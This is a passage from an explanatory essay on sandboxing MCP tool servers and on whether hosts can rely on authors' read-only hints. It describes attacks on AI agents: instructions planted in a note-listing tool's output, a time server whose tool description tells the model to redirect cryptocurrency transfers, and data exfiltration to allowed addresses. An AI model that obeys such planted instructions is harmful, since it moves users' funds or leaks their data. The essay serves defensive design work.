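| Sandbox | Hint | Dialog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Honest | Yes | The user decides |
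| Off | Falsely read-only | No | The tool deletes the note |
| On, notes folder writable | Either | No | The tool deletes the note |
| On, notes folder read-only | Either | No | The deletion fails |

In the third row, the sandbox protects the rest of the machine but not the notes. The user has to make the folder writable for `delete_note` to work, and in doing so loses the chance to stop the model from picking the wrong note. A safer rule would skip the dialog only if the author has declared the tool read-only and the sandbox prevents it from writing.

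VS Code's sandbox covers only servers that run locally on macOS or Linux, and users have to turn it on for each server. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP servers, according to Anthropic. To include the servers, users can run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends for sessions without permission prompts. A user who sees that sandboxing is on should check whether it applies to the notes server.

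### Reading and deleting in one process

A hint describes one tool, but an operating system usually confines a whole process. The notes server runs `search_notes` and `delete_note` in the same process. A read-only mount would therefore break `delete_note`, while a writable one would let `search_notes` delete notes.

The host could start the server twice:

1. The first copy can read the notes folder but not write to it. The second can do both.
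2. The host sends calls to tools declared read-only to the first copy, without a dialog.
3. It shows a dialog for every other call and sends approved calls to the second copy.

The hint decides where each call runs, so if the author falsely declares `delete_note` read-only, the call goes to the first copy and fails. The author doesn't have to write anything new.

This works less well for servers that keep information in memory between calls. If `add_note` updates a search index in the second copy, `search_notes` in the first may not find the new note. Some servers also open their database for writing at startup, so the first copy would fail before running any search.

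The second copy is also less safe than the dialog indicates. A user who approves `add_note` briefly gives the server's code write access to the whole folder, and malicious code could use it to delete other notes. Copy-on-write would also let the host run the call, show the user which files it would change, and apply the changes only after approval. That would be more useful than a dialog with the tool's name and arguments, at least for changes to local files.

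### Powerful tokens on a read-only disk

Suppose the notes are in an online service. The server needs a network connection to that service and a token, a secret string that gives it access to the user's account. If the token allows deletion, `search_notes` can erase every note even if it can't write files on the machine where it runs. This arrangement is probably common, since many servers in Bühler and colleagues' sample need both a network and environment variables. According to VS Code's warning, credentials can give sandboxed programs access beyond the user's project folder.

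A sandbox such as Sandlock can filter web requests by type, allowing those that fetch data and blocking those that delete it. This filtering is imperfect because some services use the same request type for searching and for making changes. To read encrypted requests, Sandlock also needs the server to accept a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt the traffic. A read-only token is simpler and more reliable, because the notes service itself refuses the deletion.

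A read-only token doesn't stop data theft, because the sandbox has to allow connections to the notes service and an attacker may be able to receive data there, much as the developer of `postmark-mcp` received email through Postmark. Aun and colleagues tested 91 variants of their malicious tool against a list of allowed addresses. The list blocked all 71 variants that tried to send data to the attacker's own machine, but none of the 20 that sent it to an allowed address.

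Checks on individual calls have the same limit. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that permission for a single call can't stop sensitive text from travelling as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. Schneider's analysis explains why, since this is a question of information flow. Aun and colleagues avoid this limit by running each call in fresh copies of the tool and giving each copy only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attacks.

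### Remote servers and limited credentials

A host can't sandbox a remote server, because the server runs on somebody else's machine. The host can still limit the credentials the server receives. How much this helps depends on who enforces the limit.

Suppose a stranger's server offers a tool that searches notes the user keeps with a well-known company, and declares the tool read-only. The user can log in to that company through OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account on another service, and approve read access only. If the stranger's server tries to delete a note, the company's service rejects the request. The declaration is then true of the user's account, whatever code the stranger runs.

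The protection is much weaker if the stranger also stores the notes. The login page may offer a read-only option, but the stranger controls the software that would enforce it, so the user is again relying on the stranger's word.

Limited credentials also aren't always available. *Exposed by Design* cites a scan of 7,973 public MCP servers, most of which lacked OAuth credentials. Some of those may not need access to a user's account, but if a server requires a general API key, the user can limit the server's access only if the service issues keys with fewer rights. Even with read-only access, a remote server can keep a copy of everything it reads.

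### Text from a confined server

Even a server with no write access, no network and no credentials can do harm through the text it returns. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the planted instruction came from a tool that only listed notes, so confining that tool would not have blocked it.

A tool's description can have the same effect. One server that AgentBound failed to stop provided only the current time. Its tool description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool to a particular address. The time server stayed within its own permissions.

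Confinement helps a host spot the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, because the host no longer has to rely only on tool authors' labels. If the host runs `search_notes` without network access, that tool can't send anything out. If the host gives a currency converter no files or credentials, the converter can't fetch private data by itself.

The host can then treat the whole session as the program it monitors. Under Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, the host would let the model search the notes and then block every tool with network access. The rule is a safety property, so the host can enforce it, but the user could no longer ask the agent to find a note and email it to a colleague unless the host allowed an exception.

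Confinement does not provide the same certainty that a tool's output is free of untrusted content. A malicious author can write misleading text into the program itself, so the host has to assume that any tool from an untrusted server may return such text.

### Why a confined server still needs hints

If the host enforces the limits, the hints may seem unnecessary, because the host could give every server the strictest sandbox and ignore what its author declares.

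About half of the popular servers in Bühler and colleagues' sample write files, and most need a network, so a sandbox that blocked both would break most of them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes that every server run in a container that can reach only approved network addresses and write only to designated directories. Somebody has to choose those addresses and directories for each server. In its Wassette documentation, Microsoft calls this the harder problem with containers, because users often don't know which domains a tool contacts.

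The host could find the right limits by trial and error, starting with the strictest and loosening them whenever a call fails. That would cause many interruptions, and a failed call may leave its work half done. It would also reward malicious authors, who could make their tools fail until the user granted more access. The host could instead infer the limits from the code, as AgentBound does, or from descriptions and settings, as *My Credentials, Please* does. Either kind of inference takes more work than reading a hint and can be wrong.

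By setting `readOnlyHint: true`, a tool's author declares that they expect the tool to work without write access. If the host removes write access whenever it skips the dialog, a false hint only makes the author's own tool fail. The host therefore doesn't need to trust the author, and the hint has safety weight even when it comes from a stranger.

A declaration that asks for more access is different because a host that accepts it without checking lets the author choose the limits. This would happen if an author said that `search_notes` needs to write to the user's documents and the host agreed. The host can accept a smaller set of permissions from anyone, but it needs the user's approval or some other evidence before it grants a larger one.

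MCP's four hints are also too coarse to configure most sandboxes. `readOnlyHint: true` doesn't name the folders a tool has to read, and `openWorldHint: true` doesn't name the services it contacts. If a weather tool's author lists one address, the host can show that limit to the user and then enforce it. With `openWorldHint: true` alone, the host would have to allow access to the whole network or guess which addresses the tool needs.
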